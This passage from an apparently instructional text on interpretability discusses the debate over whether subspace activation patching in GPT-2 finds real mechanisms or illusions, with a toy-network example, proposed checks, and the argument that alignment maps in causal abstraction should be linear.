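The MLP could instead contain two real signals that cancel each other, with the patch changing only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because the same pattern should then appear in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the search must have created the route.

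### Separating the cases

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction will usually have a part that later weights ignore, because nothing prevents real inputs from producing activations along such directions. Their example is the third unit of the toy network, (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 5 into 1 with the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full change, so by this test the direction that carries the signal would count as an illusion.

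The 20% arises because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patched units are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes. The toy network's output depends on only one combination of its hidden units, so the readable part of the mixed direction points the same way, and the mixed direction also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails on the toy network, but the example is weak evidence about GPT-2, where the MLP output depends on 768 combinations.

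Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The trained MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can also exaggerate the effect of a patch. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the model's preference for that name without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that halving the preference through one component is still a large effect, because a model often combines several components that carry the same signal.

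In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example by making it complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". The objection is stronger here because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only carry the answer from one prompt to the other. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

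The two groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer switched the answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP. Patching the output of that layer's attention block switched it 48% of the time, which suggests that attention supplies most of the signal. The groups disagree mostly about whether a successful patch through a dormant route counts as a discovery about the network or a mistake.

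For a claim about how the network normally performs a task, the distinction does matter, and four checks together should usually separate the cases:

- Patch the whole component. If this has no effect, a strong effect from one direction within it is suspicious.
- Patch only the part of the direction that later weights can read, rescaled to length one.
- Compare the patched activations with real ones. In the toy network, the mixed direction sets the second unit to 2, although real inputs always leave it at 0.
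- Find out which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read it. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues traced both.

The comparison with real activations depends on choosing sensible axes. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer of the toy network swaps the genuine and mixed directions, so it is impossible to tell from that layer alone which is genuine. In a transformer, the architecture fixes the boundary between an MLP and the residual stream, and a rotation within one component can't remove it.

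These checks would also be worth running on minimal viable subspaces, which are found by optimising behaviour. The risk is lower for these subspaces because the search takes place in the residual stream. Everything earlier layers have contributed at a token position passes through this stream, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues also found no direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that all later components ignore.

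### Alignment maps that are too powerful

Distributed alignment search is part of causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, then changes a variable, translates the result back into an activation, and checks whether the network's output changes as it would under the algorithm. Most studies use linear maps, so each variable corresponds to a subspace and changing the variable means patching that subspace.

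The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they call reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily powerful. A successful match would then carry no information about the network.

For example, suppose an early layer encodes the English word in a prompt, but the model has not yet translated it into French. A powerful enough map could compute the French word, swap it for another, and output an activation that makes the later layers produce the new word. The experiment would appear to find a variable for the French word at that layer, even though the map did the translation.

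Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this. A linear map can form weighted sums of hidden units but can't act as a lookup table, so many proposed matches will fail. A match that succeeds shows that the network represents the variable along a fixed set of directions, which is the form that PCA, CP and the interventions in this section can detect.

The restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, though, which doesn't follow from causal abstraction. If a network represents a variable along a curve, for example, a linear match can fail even though the network uses the variable. A mixture of factor analysers allows more freedom than a single subspace and much less than an arbitrary function, but the question of how much freedom is too much remains. According to Sutter and colleagues, if the map doesn't have to be linear, there is no principled way to trade its complexity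 against its accuracy.

Linear maps can also overfit, and they can still have the problem with patching, which can arise with only one direction. A practical safeguard for any kind of map is the untrained-network control from the previous section, in which the map is fitted again to a copy of the network with random weights.
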